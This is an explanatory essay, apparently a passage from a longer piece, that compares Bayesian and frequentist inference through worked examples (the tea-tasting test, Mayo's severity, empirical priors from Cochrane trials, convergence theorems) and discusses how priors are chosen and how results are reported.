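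A Bayes rule minimises the expected loss under some prior. Wald showed that if there are finitely many possible truths, and rules may include random choices, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. With infinitely many possible truths, the result needs further conditions, and an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. For example, using the sample mean to estimate the mean of a normal distribution is the limit of Bayes rules with wider and wider normal priors.

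The nine-or-more rule must therefore be a Bayes rule for someone choosing between guessing and a hit rate of 0.75. A Bayesian would reject guessing when the Bayes factor in favour of ability is greater than the prior odds on guessing multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. That Bayes factor is 6.4 for eight right answers and 19.2 for nine, so the product must be between those figures:

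| Prior probability of guessing | Costs that make nine or more the best cutoff |
|---|---|
| 50% | A false alarm is 6 to 19 times as bad as a miss |
| 90% | A false alarm is 0.7 to 2.1 times as bad as a miss |
| 99% | A miss is 5 to 15 times as bad as a false alarm |

The experimenter may hold none of these opinions. The theorem shows that somebody with a prior would choose the same rule, but it doesn't show that the experimenter has that prior or ought to. Savage thought that studying admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, but added that he wasn't claiming mathematical finality.

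Wald's approach counts against using the same significance level in every study. Suppose an investigator runs many studies to test whether a mean is 0 or 1, where the standard deviation is 1. Half the studies take one measurement and half take 25. A 5% level in every study gives an average miss rate of 37%. Using 9.4% in the small studies and 0.6% in the large ones keeps the average false-alarm rate at 5% but lowers the miss rate to 32%. An investigator who applied one prior and one set of costs throughout would never choose 5% for both. A frequentist who wants a guarantee for each study instead of for the whole series can still defend the 5% level, but must accept more errors overall.

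Admissibility is also a low standard. A rule that declares every taster to be guessing, whatever their score, is admissible, because any rule that sometimes rejects guessing will sometimes give a false alarm. It is the Bayes rule for someone who was certain from the start that the taster was guessing. A limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible. The sample means are such a limit, but the statistician Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when three or more normal means are estimated together, another method has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

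### Schervish's charge against p-values

We shouldn't be more confident that someone is over six feet tall than that they are over five feet, to use an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. In *P Values*, the statistician Mark Schervish (1996) applied the same rule to evidence. If one hypothesis implies another, the data can't support the first more than the second. He showed that p-values break this rule and concluded that they can't measure support.

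If a taster gets 60 of 100 pairs right, the z-score is 2. The hypothesis that the hit rate is exactly 1/2 then has a two-sided p-value of 0.046. The broader hypothesis that the rate is at most 1/2 has a smaller, one-sided p-value of 0.023, although it must be true if the first one is. Schervish cites a court case against the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond in which the plaintiff's expert had to explain to the judge why the right p-value was 0.037, from a one-sided test, rather than 0.074.

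Some statisticians say that one-sided and two-sided tests are too different to compare, so Schervish also compared two hypotheses of the same kind. A single measurement of 2.18 comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each hypothesis puts the mean within an interval. For the standard most powerful unbiased test, the p-value here is the sum of two probabilities, which are the chances of a measurement of at least 2.18 if the mean is at the lower end and if it is at the upper end:

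| Hypothesis about the mean | Chance from lower end | Chance from upper end | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0037 | 0.0465 | 0.0502 |
| Between −0.82 and 0.52 | 0.0013 | 0.0485 | 0.0498 |

At the 0.05 level, a researcher would reject the wider interval but not the narrower one inside it. In *p-values are inconsistent*, Cook compares this to accepting that we have found a bear while doubting that we have found a mammal.

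Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, replies that the problem comes from choosing the p-value to maximise power. He would instead take the largest two-sided p-value of any single mean in the interval. This gives 0.093 for the narrow interval and 0.097 for the wide one, so the wide interval gets the larger p-value, as it should. However, power falls from 80% to 71% in one of his examples. Schervish had considered this solution and thought it not very useful, because every interval that contains the measurement gets a p-value of 1. Greenland accepts that consequence because he thinks a p-value measures how compatible the data are with a hypothesis, and compatibility is weaker than support.

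Lavine and Schervish showed in *Bayes Factors* that Bayes factors have the same flaw. Suppose a taster's hit rate is 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with equal prior probabilities, and the taster gets nine right out of ten. The Bayes factor for a hit rate of 0.75 against the other two is 38, but the Bayes factor for "0.75 or 1" against 0.5 is only 9.6. Both hypotheses have the same posterior probability, 95%, because the one mistake rules out a hit rate of 1. But "0.75 or 1" had a higher prior probability, so its probability rose by less.

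Posterior probabilities always satisfy Schervish's condition, which favours Bayesian methods if we want to know how believable a hypothesis is after seeing the data. But a measure of how much the data changed the hypothesis's credibility can reasonably violate the condition. So the fact that p-values violate it doesn't show that they are useless, or that every measure of evidence needs a prior.

### Hidden priors

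Bayesians also say that frequentists already use priors without stating them. A laboratory chooses which compounds to test partly by how likely they are to work. A researcher may publish a p-value of 0.001 for a new painkiller, but will probably check the equipment after getting the same p-value for precognition. Bayesians argue that if plausibility influences these decisions, it should appear in the analysis, where others can criticise it.

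Rechecking surprising findings can have the same effect as giving them a lower prior. Suppose a researcher accepts an expected finding after one significant result, but accepts a surprising one only after significant results in two independent tests. With a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8, one significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by 16, and two multiply them by 256. An expected effect with even prior odds would reach 16 to 1 after one significant result, and a surprising effect with prior odds of 1 to 16 would reach the same odds after two. A Bayesian who required the same final odds for every claim could therefore follow this policy.

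The choice of significance level draws a similar charge. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, recounts how the statistician Tony O'Hagan criticised the five-sigma standard that physicists used for the Higgs boson in 2012. O'Hagan said the standard made sense only if the particle's existence had been extremely improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be disastrous, and he thought neither was true.

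Frequentists can also answer with O'Hagan's second condition, because a strict threshold can reflect how serious an error would be instead of a low prior. As the table for the tea test showed, the same cutoff fits many combinations of prior and seriousness. Background knowledge can also improve a design without being expressed as a probability. An experimenter who knows that a sensor drifts in hot weather can cool the room without calculating the probability of a fault.

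This answer was harder for Fisher to give. Sprenger explains that Fisher thought scientists doing pure research could only pretend to estimate the consequences of a wrong conclusion, and that they rarely had reliable information on which to base a prior. If those consequences can't justify demanding more evidence for precognition than for a painkiller, the most natural reason left is that precognition is less plausible. Fisher could use that judgement informally, but he could not then say that his conclusions were free of it.

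## Why do frequentists decline to give hypotheses probabilities?

Frequentists have opinions about hypotheses, and some let those opinions influence which test they choose, but they don't include them in the analysis as probabilities. Neyman, Fisher and Mayo defend this refusal in different ways, so a Bayesian who answers one of them may not have answered the others.

### A fixed hypothesis has no frequency

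Neyman treated probability as a mathematical model of how often things happen. In 1977 he joked that the credit for discovering such frequencies belonged to the first crook who loaded a die, who must have noticed that the die's tendency to fall on each face was as stable as its weight. He also quoted the mathematician Richard von Mises, who said his theory of probability had nothing to do with whether Germany would ever again go to war with Liberia.

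A fixed quantity has no useful frequency, even if nobody knows its value. Neyman's example was the thousandth decimal of pi. It is a 9 every time anyone calculates it, so the probability of a 9 is 1 and the probability of any other digit is 0. If someone repeatedly picks a decimal place at random, about 1/10 of the picks will be 9s, so the probability of a 9 is about 1/10. Frequentists treat the claim that a drug works like the thousandth decimal, because it is either true or false and its probability can only be 1 or 0.

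Neyman applied the same reasoning to confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Fisher complained that Neyman accepted this general statement but rejected it once it contained actual numbers, such as a 95% probability that a mean lies between 92.99 and 93.01. Neyman (1956) answered in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* with the example of a fair coin. The probability of getting exactly one head in two tosses is 1/2. If both tosses land heads, substituting the observed number into that statement gives the absurd result that 2 equals 1 with probability 1/2.

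Neyman was right that the success rate of a method doesn't automatically carry over to one of its results. But a Bayesian can agree and reply that a degree of belief is a different kind of probability. Neyman partly accepted this in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), where he thought that a theory of how strongly people believe things could be a good model of mental processes. He objected to Jeffreys's assumption that there is a single reasonable degree of belief for everyone with the same evidence, an assumption that subjective Bayesians such as Savage also rejected.

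### Fisher on evidence and opinion

Fisher wanted a measure of how much confidence the data justify, but he didn't think a prior could help provide one. Reasoning from data to causes with Bayes' theorem was then called "inverse probability", and Fisher (1922) compared it to an "impenetrable jungle" that stopped statisticians from forming precise concepts. Fisher (1936) blamed "infinite confusion" on the old assumption that every uncertain inference must be expressed as a probability, which he thought had led people to define probability in psychological terms. Sprenger quotes him as saying that theorems about "mere psychological tendencies" are "useless for scientific purposes".

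Fisher preferred p-values for testing a null hypothesis and likelihoods for comparing possible values of a parameter. In 1956 he discussed a test of whether the stars are scattered at random, which had a p-value of about 1 in 33,000. He thought this result excluded the random theory. Someone with a high enough prior for random scattering could still have a high posterior, but Fisher thought this would only show that posterior probabilities can't express our reluctance to accept a hypothesis that a significance test strongly contradicts.

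A Bayesian can partly answer this objection by reporting the Bayes factor separately from the prior probability of the hypothesis. But the Bayes factor still depends on a prior for the size of the effect, and the dispute over Bem's experiments showed that this prior is partly a matter of opinion.

Fisher also tried to obtain probabilities for parameters without a prior. He called them fiducial probabilities, and would have said that the mean in the example above had a 95% fiducial probability of lying between 92.99 and 93.01. Savage described this as trying to make the Bayesian omelette without breaking the Bayesian eggs. Few statisticians now accept the argument in Fisher's form, but Mayo's severity gives the same numbers in simple cases.

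### Inductive behaviour

Neyman thought that research ends with a decision about what to do next. Scientists imagine hypotheses, deduce what each one predicts, and then adjust their actions to the data by "an act of will". He called this last step inductive behaviour, in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning".

Neyman illustrated his point with an example from Fisher's textbook, about the coat colours of mice. The p-value was below 0.01, and Fisher concluded that the departures from the expected proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a p-value that low has a 1% chance of occurring when the null is true. Fisher had taken a calculated risk, and would presumably plan his next experiments as if the null were false.

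Actions also depend on more than beliefs. Neyman was firmly convinced that his holiday flight would not crash, but he still bought insurance. He wrote that "the beliefs of particular scientists are a very personal matter" and that it was useless to regulate them with a formula. He left room for prior opinion only in the choice of a rule. He thought statisticians should work out what happens to people who follow various rules, so that each person can pick one that suits their preferences and beliefs.

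Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, begins his account of the dispute with a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society in December 1934, where Fisher presented a paper on drawing conclusions from samples. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) accused his opponents of confusing scientific tests with acceptance procedures, the rules by which a factory passes or rejects batches of goods. A factory samples one batch after another and can put a price on its mistakes, whereas a scientist often has a single set of data, wants to learn from it, and can change their mind later. Fisher thought the phrase "inductive behavior" misled mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences.

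Pearson replied that the idea was his own and had not come from industry or from Russian thinking about five-year plans. But he described inductive behaviour as Neyman's field rather than his. Neyman answered that Fisher also made decisions, sometimes carelessly. In early field trials that combined several fertilisers, Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates checked whether the effect of one fertiliser depended on another. If they found no significant sign that it did, they advised analysing the results as if it didn't. Some of these trials repeated each combination three times or fewer. Neyman had shown in 1935 that trials with three repetitions could produce misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested.

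Neyman made the better case about the fertiliser trials, because farmers would act on the results and power determines how often the advice is wrong. But Fisher's complaint still matters to someone who wants to know what a single study's data show, because a low error rate over many studies doesn't directly answer that question.

### Severity

In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) argue that error rates can also help us interpret a particular result. They count data as good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. A claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed less well if the claim had been false.

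In one of Mayo's examples, the water leaving a plant should have an average temperature of at most 150 degrees. Inspectors take 100 readings with a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of the average is 1. The readings average 152. The z-score is 2 and the one-sided p-value is 0.023, so the inspectors reject the null hypothesis that the true mean is at most 150. They still need to know how far above 150 the true mean might be.

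If the claim that the true mean is above 151 is false, the mean is 151 or lower. Of these values, 151 is the hardest case for the test because it is the most likely to produce high averages. Even if the mean were exactly 151, the average would be below 152 with a probability of 0.84, because 152 is one standard error above 151. The severity of the claim is therefore 0.84. For any claim that the mean is above m, the severity is the probability of an average below 152 if the mean were exactly m.

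The last column of the table shows a larger study with 10,000 readings, a standard error of 0.1 and an average of 150.2. Its p-value is also 0.023.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity: 100 readings, average 152 | Severity: 10,000 readings, average 150.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Above 150.1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 | Almost 0 |
| Above 152 | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 | Almost 0 |

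Both studies are good evidence that the water is too warm. But the larger study is evidence of an excess of only about a tenth of a degree, and taking its p-value as a sign of a large excess would be a serious mistake.

Assessing severity also helps prevent a mistake about power. In the smaller study, an average of 152 is poor evidence that the true mean is higher than 153, because a mean of 153 would have given an average above 152 in 84% of studies. The mistake is to treat a significant result as good evidence for a mean of 153 or more because the test, at a one-sided level of 0.025, had 85% power to detect a mean of 153.

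The same method applies to non-significant results. Suppose the 100 readings had averaged 151, with a p-value of 0.16. The claim that the mean is at most 153 would have a severity of 0.98, but the claim that it is at most 150 would have only 0.16. The inspectors could rule out a large excess, but they couldn't declare the water safe. Fisher and Yates made the second kind of claim when they treated a non-significant result as showing that fertilisers didn't affect each other.

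The calculation must also account for how the inspectors found the result. Suppose they tested twenty plants and reported only the one with the highest average, which was 152. If all twenty had a true mean of 150, the highest average would be below 152 in only 63% of such surveys. The severity of the claim that this plant's true mean is above 150 therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.63.

### Is severity a posterior probability in disguise?

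With a flat prior, the posterior for the single plant's mean is a bell curve centred on 152 with a standard deviation of 1. The probabilities that the mean is above 151, 152 and 153 are then 0.84, 0.5 and 0.16, the same as the severities. A Bayesian can therefore say that Mayo relies on a flat prior but avoids having to defend it.

Mayo denies that severity is the probability of a claim. In her view, 0.84 describes how capable the test was of exposing an error. Severity also differs from the probability a flat prior gives when the plant is selected for having the highest average of the twenty. A Bayesian with a separate flat prior for each plant would still give a 98% probability that the selected plant is above 150, whereas the severity is 0.63. But a Bayesian who expected the plants to be similar would also lower the 98%, so the comparison doesn't favour Mayo over all Bayesians.

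Sprenger objects that severity is so closely related to one-sided p-values that it is a poor guide to how credible a claim is. Suppose the plant's long record gives an engineer a bell-curve prior centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 1. After the inspection, the engineer's posterior is centred on 151, so the claim that the mean is above 151 has a probability of 50%. The severity for that claim is still 0.84, because the calculation doesn't use the plant's record.

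The objection seems stronger for Bem's first experiment. Taken at face value, its p-value gives a severity of about 0.99 for the claim that people could pick the right side of the screen more than half the time. Mayo can answer that a severe test of this statistical claim is not a severe test of precognition. Flexible analysis or a hidden mistake could easily have produced the same score, and the experiment did little to rule them out. This is a good answer for flawed experiments. But if two flawless experiments, one on a painkiller and one on precognition, gave equally severe results, most people would still believe the first more readily, although severity gives them no reason to.

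Mayo thinks that prior beliefs can make matters worse. In *Why I am not a “dualist” in the sense of Sander Greenland*, Mayo (2013) imagines a researcher who already believes an implausible theory, such as that ovulation affects women's political preferences. The researcher gets a low p-value from a badly controlled study, and Bayes' theorem then makes the theory seem even more probable.

Suppose the researcher gives the theory a prior probability of 50%, and thinks a significant result has an 80% chance if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. After a significant result, the posterior is 94%. If the researcher tried so many analyses that a significant result had a 60% chance even if the theory were false, the posterior should be only 57%. The mistake is using 5% instead of 60%, and both a Bayesian and a frequentist would need to correct it. Mayo's practical advice still seems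 right. Simulating how easily the study could produce a low p-value would be more persuasive than telling the researcher that they don't really believe the theory.

Mayo was replying to Greenland, who wants researchers to learn both a frequentist and a Bayesian interpretation of every procedure. A 95% confidence interval is also a 95% posterior interval under certain priors. If those priors conflict with what researchers already know, the researchers shouldn't treat the interval as having a 95% chance of containing the truth. Greenland said he had taught this way for over thirty years and that it reduced misreadings. Mayo worried that the two methods could both support the same bad inference.

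### Does the long run describe the case at hand?

Berger and Wolpert gave a simple example of how an error rate can mislead. Suppose a thermometer reads either one degree too high or one degree too low, with equal probability, and we take two readings. Half the time the readings differ, so the true temperature is halfway between them and we are certainly right. The other half of the time they agree, and we guess that the temperature is one degree lower, which is right in half of those cases. The method is therefore right 75% of the time.

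After readings of 149 and 151, we know the temperature is 150. After two readings of 151, it could be 150 or 152, and the procedure we used to guess 150 is right only half the time in such cases. Once we have seen the readings, we shouldn't have 75% confidence in the answer in either case.

A frequentist can reply that the relevant repetitions are those in which the readings agree or differ as they did this time. This gives the sensible figures of 50% and 100% without a prior. Other problems may have several ways to choose the relevant repetitions, as the debate over Birnbaum's proof showed, and each may give a different error rate. A Bayesian avoids that choice by using only the observed data, but has to choose a prior.

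### Testing a Bayesian model

Some statisticians use Bayes' theorem for inference within a model but use frequentist methods to check the model. George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need both, because they alternate between estimating quantities and criticising their assumptions. Donald Rubin similarly argued in 1984 that applied Bayesians should be free to use frequency calculations. Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi developed this position into a philosophy of Bayesian statistics in 2013.

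Frequentists start from the limitation behind Cromwell's rule, that Bayes' theorem can't move probability to a model the analyst left out. If all the listed models are wrong, the posterior will usually favour the least bad one without revealing the problem. The analyst could reserve some prior probability for "something else", but would then need to know how probable the data are under "something else", which nobody can calculate.

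Suppose a tea taster gets the first ten pairs right and then only five of the next ten. A Bayesian who assumes a constant hit rate, with a flat prior from 0 to 1, gets a posterior with an average of 73%. The posterior would be the same if the five mistakes had been spread evenly through the test, because only the total matters under this model. But the order suggests that the taster got tired, and no prior on a constant hit rate can allow for that.

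Rubin's method is to check the model by simulation:

1. Draw a hit rate at random from the posterior.
2. Simulate twenty answers from a taster with that hit rate.
3. Count how many more the simulated taster gets right in the first half than in the second.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the simulated differences with the real one.

The observed difference is five, and only about 1% of the simulated tasters do at least that much better in the first half. This 1% is a kind of p-value that is averaged over the posterior instead of assuming a single hit rate. The analyst might now switch to a model in which the hit rate can fall during the test.

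Gelman and Shalizi consider checking models against data closer to Karl Popper's view of science, in which researchers try to refute bold theories, than to the picture of a Bayesian who gradually becomes certain of the truth. Sprenger notes that they use Bayesian methods as a technical tool without being subjectivists. They regard the prior as part of the model, so the data can count against it too. They also assume that every model is false in some respect, so they check a model to find where it fails.

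Frequency calculations can also show how a Bayesian method performs when its prior is wrong. In the water example, the engineer's 95% posterior interval is 149.6 to 152.4. If the true means of plants varied as the engineer's prior assumes, intervals calculated this way would contain the true mean 95% of the time. For a plant whose true mean is 153, they would do so only 41% of the time. An inspector whose job is to catch overheated plants would have good reason to care about this poor coverage, though a strict subjectivist may reply that it hardly matters because the engineer thought such a plant very unlikely.

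These checks can miss real faults because the simulations come from a model already fitted to the same data, so they tend to resemble the data too closely. The analyst also has to choose what to compare. In the tea test, comparing the total number of right answers would not have revealed the problem, because the model was fitted to that total. The analyst found it by suspecting that the taster might get tired, a possibility they had not given a prior probability.

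## Where should a prior come from, and what if people disagree?

A Bayesian can base a prior on personal judgement, expert opinion, a formal rule or data from similar studies. These sources can give different priors for the same experiment, so the analyst also needs a way to report the results to people who would have chosen a different prior.

### Personal and expert judgement

For de Finetti and Savage, a prior is an opinion, and people may hold any opinion that obeys the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even strict subjectivists expect a prior to take account of known facts, and that the posterior from one study can serve as the prior for the next.

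People often don't know exactly what their opinion is. De Finetti's theorem helps by linking every prior to a set of predictions. If someone thinks the order of a tea taster's right and wrong answers is irrelevant, their predictions match those of a person who assumes a constant hit rate and has some prior for it. With a flat prior from 0 to 1, the probability that the next answer is right is (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r right answers out of n. This is 1/2 before the test, 2/3 after one right answer and 11/12 after ten right answers in a row. Anyone who thinks 2/3 is too high after a single pair of cups needs a prior more concentrated around 1/2. A prior equivalent to having seen 100 earlier pairs, half of them answered correctly, gives 50.5% after one right answer and 55% after ten in a row.

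Personal priors can also reflect wishful thinking. In an exchange published by Gelman (2017), Jon Baron worried that researchers are usually too optimistic about the earlier evidence for their ideas, and that using a prior would therefore make them even more overconfident. Gelman answered that researchers should justify every part of a model and leave a "paper trail". Doing so makes a bad reason easier to spot, but it doesn't help much when there is little earlier evidence to cite.

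Asking several experts makes the prior depend less on one person's hopes. An interviewer might ask a cardiologist to estimate how much a new drug will lower blood pressure and to give a range that she is 95% sure contains the answer. If she estimates 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), with a range of 6 to 14, a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2 fits her answers.

Combining experts' opinions is harder. Suppose a second cardiologist expects no effect and is 95% sure that it lies within 4 mmHg of zero. Averaging the centres of the two curves gives a bell curve centred on 5, which puts a 68% probability on an effect between 3 and 7 mmHg, though each expert gave that range only about 7%. Averaging the curves themselves with equal weight keeps the probability at about 7%, but the resulting prior has two peaks and matches neither expert's opinion.

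In practice, analysts often follow a looser procedure than this. *bayprior* (2026), a paper on software for building and checking priors, notes that they may collect expert opinions without a structured procedure and judge by eye whether the prior conflicts with the data. Experts who have read the same published studies may also share the same biases, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

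### Formal rules

Formal rules are meant to keep personal opinion out of the prior. The simplest is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. For a parameter that can take any value in a range, this means a flat prior. But a prior that is flat on one scale is usually not flat on another.

The standard illustration is Bertrand's paradox. Someone throws a long needle onto a circle, and we want the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if every angle between the needle and the edge of the circle is equally probable, but 1/2 if every distance between the needle and the centre is equally probable. Jaynes argued that the problem has a single answer, because the probability shouldn't change if we move the circle slightly or make it a little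 bigger. That requirement gives 1/2. However, many scientific problems have no such symmetry to determine the prior.

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior higher at parameter values where the data would be more informative, so that analysts who use different scales get the same answer. Bernardo proposed the reference prior, which James Berger helped to develop. It maximises the expected difference between prior and posterior, so that the data have as much influence as possible. Some analysts report more than one of these priors. For example, *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) considers a uniform prior, a Jeffreys prior and a reference prior for the same model.

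For a tea taster, the choice matters little once there are enough data:

| Prior | Average posterior hit rate after 9 right out of 10 | After 90 right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the hit rate | 0.833 | 0.892 |
| Flat on the chance of getting two pairs right in a row | 0.846 | 0.893 |
| Jeffreys's rule | 0.864 | 0.896 |

The main weakness of formal rules is that they leave out what people know. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman (2020) write that flat or weak priors "lead to terrible inferences about things we care about". They add that giving up such priors would go against most Bayesian practice.

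### Why a flat prior is not neutral

A flat prior can mislead, as Gelman shows with the example of a study of sex ratios. A sociologist had found that 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The corrected p-value was 0.2, which under a flat prior gives a 90% probability that the most attractive parents are more likely than others to have girls.

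A flat prior is a strong claim about the size of the effect, though it may look cautious. Spread evenly over every possible difference from −100 to +100 percentage points, it gives a 99.5% probability to differences larger than half a point. The known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, all have effects smaller than that. Under the flat prior, an effect of several points is therefore quite ordinary, and the data then make a positive effect look probable. Gelman's informed prior led to a weaker conclusion because it ruled out most of the large effects.

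Gelman also argues that 90% is absurd because chance alone would produce a result this strong 20% of the time. A commenter on the post rightly objected, since a p-value can't show by itself whether a posterior probability is too high. The flat prior better explains what went wrong.

The same problem affects routine results. An estimate one standard error above zero is about what chance would produce, but with a flat prior it implies an 84% probability that the true effect is positive. The statistician Frank Harrell similarly argues that analysts who claim to know nothing about a medical treatment still know that it almost certainly isn't a complete cure.

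When another commenter asked what it meant not to believe the 90%, Gelman gave two answers. He would not bet at 9 to 1, and he thought claims like this one would turn out true less than 90% of the time. The second answer is about frequencies, so records of many studies can help test it.

### Priors from the records of similar studies

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews to find out what a given z-score usually means. Nobody knows the true effects in these trials, but their distribution can be estimated. The z-scores vary because the true effects differ and because of chance, which alone would give them a variance of 1. Subtracting 1 from the total variance therefore leaves the variance of the true effects, measured in standard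 errors. Van Zwet and colleagues found that a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, fitted the z-scores well, and they subtracted 1 from the variance of each curve.

The typical true effect was small compared with its standard error. The median trial had only a 13% chance of a significant result, and about 88% of trials had less than 80% power. Power was low even though investigators usually chose a sample large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit, because many treatments turned out not to have one.

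The estimated distribution can serve as a prior for a new trial. The table applies it to three z-scores and compares it with a flat prior:

| Z-score | Two-sided p-value | Average true effect, as a share of the estimate | Probability that the estimate has the right direction | Same probability with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 56% | 76% | 84% |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 63% | 93% | 97.5% |
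| 3 | 0.003 | 73% | 99% | 99.9% |

A barely significant trial therefore usually has the direction right but exaggerates the effect. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the median exaggeration is a factor of 1.7 when z = 1.96. For strong results, the usual 95% confidence interval also contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. Their distribution implies a rate of about 87% at a z-score of 3. These figures support Gelman's suspicion about flat priors, at least for medical trials.

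The weakness of this method is that someone has to decide which studies count as similar. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, made the same calculation for two smaller collections, one of 86 replications of psychology studies and one of 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials of new treatments. For a psychology estimate with z = 1.96, they would divide by 1.7 and put the chance of a wrong sign at 9%. For a phase 3 estimate with the same z, they would divide by only 1.15 and put the chance at 3%.

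A phase 3 trial that just reaches significance also belongs to the larger group of all randomised trials. Its estimate shrinks to 87% of its original size if we compare it with other phase 3 trials, but to 63% if we use the whole Cochrane collection. Mayo raised this problem about Isaac and his town. The narrower group seems better here because it reflects something relevant we know about the trial, but it contains far fewer studies.

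Van Zwet and colleagues expected objections from frequentists, who may not want to mix a trial with other trials, and from Bayesians, who may think they know more about a treatment than they could learn from a broad average. The researchers suggest that a Bayesian with extra reasons for optimism could treat the averaged probability of success as a lower bound.

Records can also be biased if researchers don't publish disappointing results. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed 23,551 of the Cochrane z-scores and found results consistent with limited publication bias. Allowing for this bias meant discarding about three-quarters of the z-scores, which made the intervals much wider. In fields where selective publication is more common, a prior taken from published estimates would put too much weight on large effects.

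### When data bring people together

Savage argued that enough data would remove most disagreement about priors. If people consider a finite list of hypotheses, and one of them is true, anyone who gave it a prior above zero is almost certain to end up nearly sure of it. The observations must be independent, and the hypotheses must give them different probabilities. Each observation then multiplies everyone's odds between any two hypotheses by the same factor, and in the long run these factors favour the true hypothesis.

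Suppose three people consider whether a taster is guessing or has a hit rate of 0.75, and that the taster gets exactly three out of every four pairs right:

| Pairs tested | Bayes factor in favour of ability | Posterior from a 50% prior | From a 1% prior | From a 0.01% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 14 | 93% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 187 | 99.5% | 65% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 480,000 | over 99.99% | 99.98% | 98% |

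The data first push these people further apart. After 20 pairs, the gap between the first two has grown from 49 percentage points to 81. The first person's odds are always 99 times the second's, and the two agree in the end only because both probabilities are so close to 1 that the difference no longer matters.

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result, which doesn't require a list of hypotheses. If two people agree about which events have a probability of zero, each must be certain that their predictions about the future will become practically the same as they share more and more observations. The theorem doesn't apply to people who break Cromwell's rule in different ways, for example if one gives clairvoyance a small probability and the other gives it none.

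The certainty in this theorem depends on each person's own assumptions. The British statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian weather forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, meaning that it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sensible forecaster would admit that the weather model might be wrong. Certainty that comes from such a model is therefore not very reassuring.

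People can also disagree about the likelihoods, in which case more data may not help. According to *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026), published Bayesian analyses of how the pandemic began reach widely varying final odds, mostly because of a few extremely large likelihood factors. Suppose one analyst thinks a clue is 1,000 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and a second analyst thinks it is only twice as probable. This disagreement alone puts their final odds a factor of 500 apart, whereas starting from priors of 80% and 20% would put them only a factor of 16 apart. If they disagree in the same way about the next clue, the gap will widen again. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to evidence whose likelihood is hard to estimate. This limits the damage from a single bad estimate, but the analyst still has to judge which evidence that is.

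Sometimes there are too few data to outweigh the prior. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that detectors pick up when black holes merge. The signal contains little information about some properties of the black holes, such as their spins, so estimates of them depend heavily on the prior. Physicists at first used priors meant to express ignorance. After observing more mergers, they estimated how masses and spins vary across the population and used that distribution as the prior for each merger. For one event, GW170729, this lowered a mass estimate from 45 to 38 times the mass of the sun. The new analysis also no longer excluded an effective spin of zero.

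Linnemann and Wüthrich found that physicists treat a result that depends strongly on the prior as a reason to collect more data, even if the hypothesis has become much more probable. They conclude that the more a result depends on the prior, the better the evidence for the prior must be. By this standard, the population-based estimates deserve more trust than the original ones, although physicists still had to make assumptions about the shape of the population.

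### Reporting results to people who disagree

*Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) warns that a sufficiently informative prior, such as one with a lump of probability on the null, can largely determine the conclusion in advance. An analyst can choose such a prior without meaning to fix the answer. A meta-analysis of 22 trials concluded that vitamin E is unlikely to affect death rates at any dose. In a critique in Rafi's *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss*, Greenland objects that the meta-analysis used priors that put extra weight on no effect, without evidence for doing so. There were reasons to expect some effect, since earlier work suggesting a benefit had prompted the trials, and vitamin E must be toxic at some dose. Greenland's own analysis gave weaker support for the null.

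*FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, 2026) proposes two rules for medical trials. Analysts should state the prior clearly, and readers should be able to assess how much it influenced the result. An analyst can largely meet the second rule by also publishing the estimate and its standard error, which readers can combine with their own priors. A commenter on Gelman's sex-ratio post thought this would make arguments about the right prior unnecessary. For example, if the estimated difference is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 6, the data are only 1.1 times as probable under a true difference of 1 point as under one of half a point, so someone choosing between those two values should hardly change their mind, whatever their prior. But many readers want a conclusion and won't do the calculation themselves.

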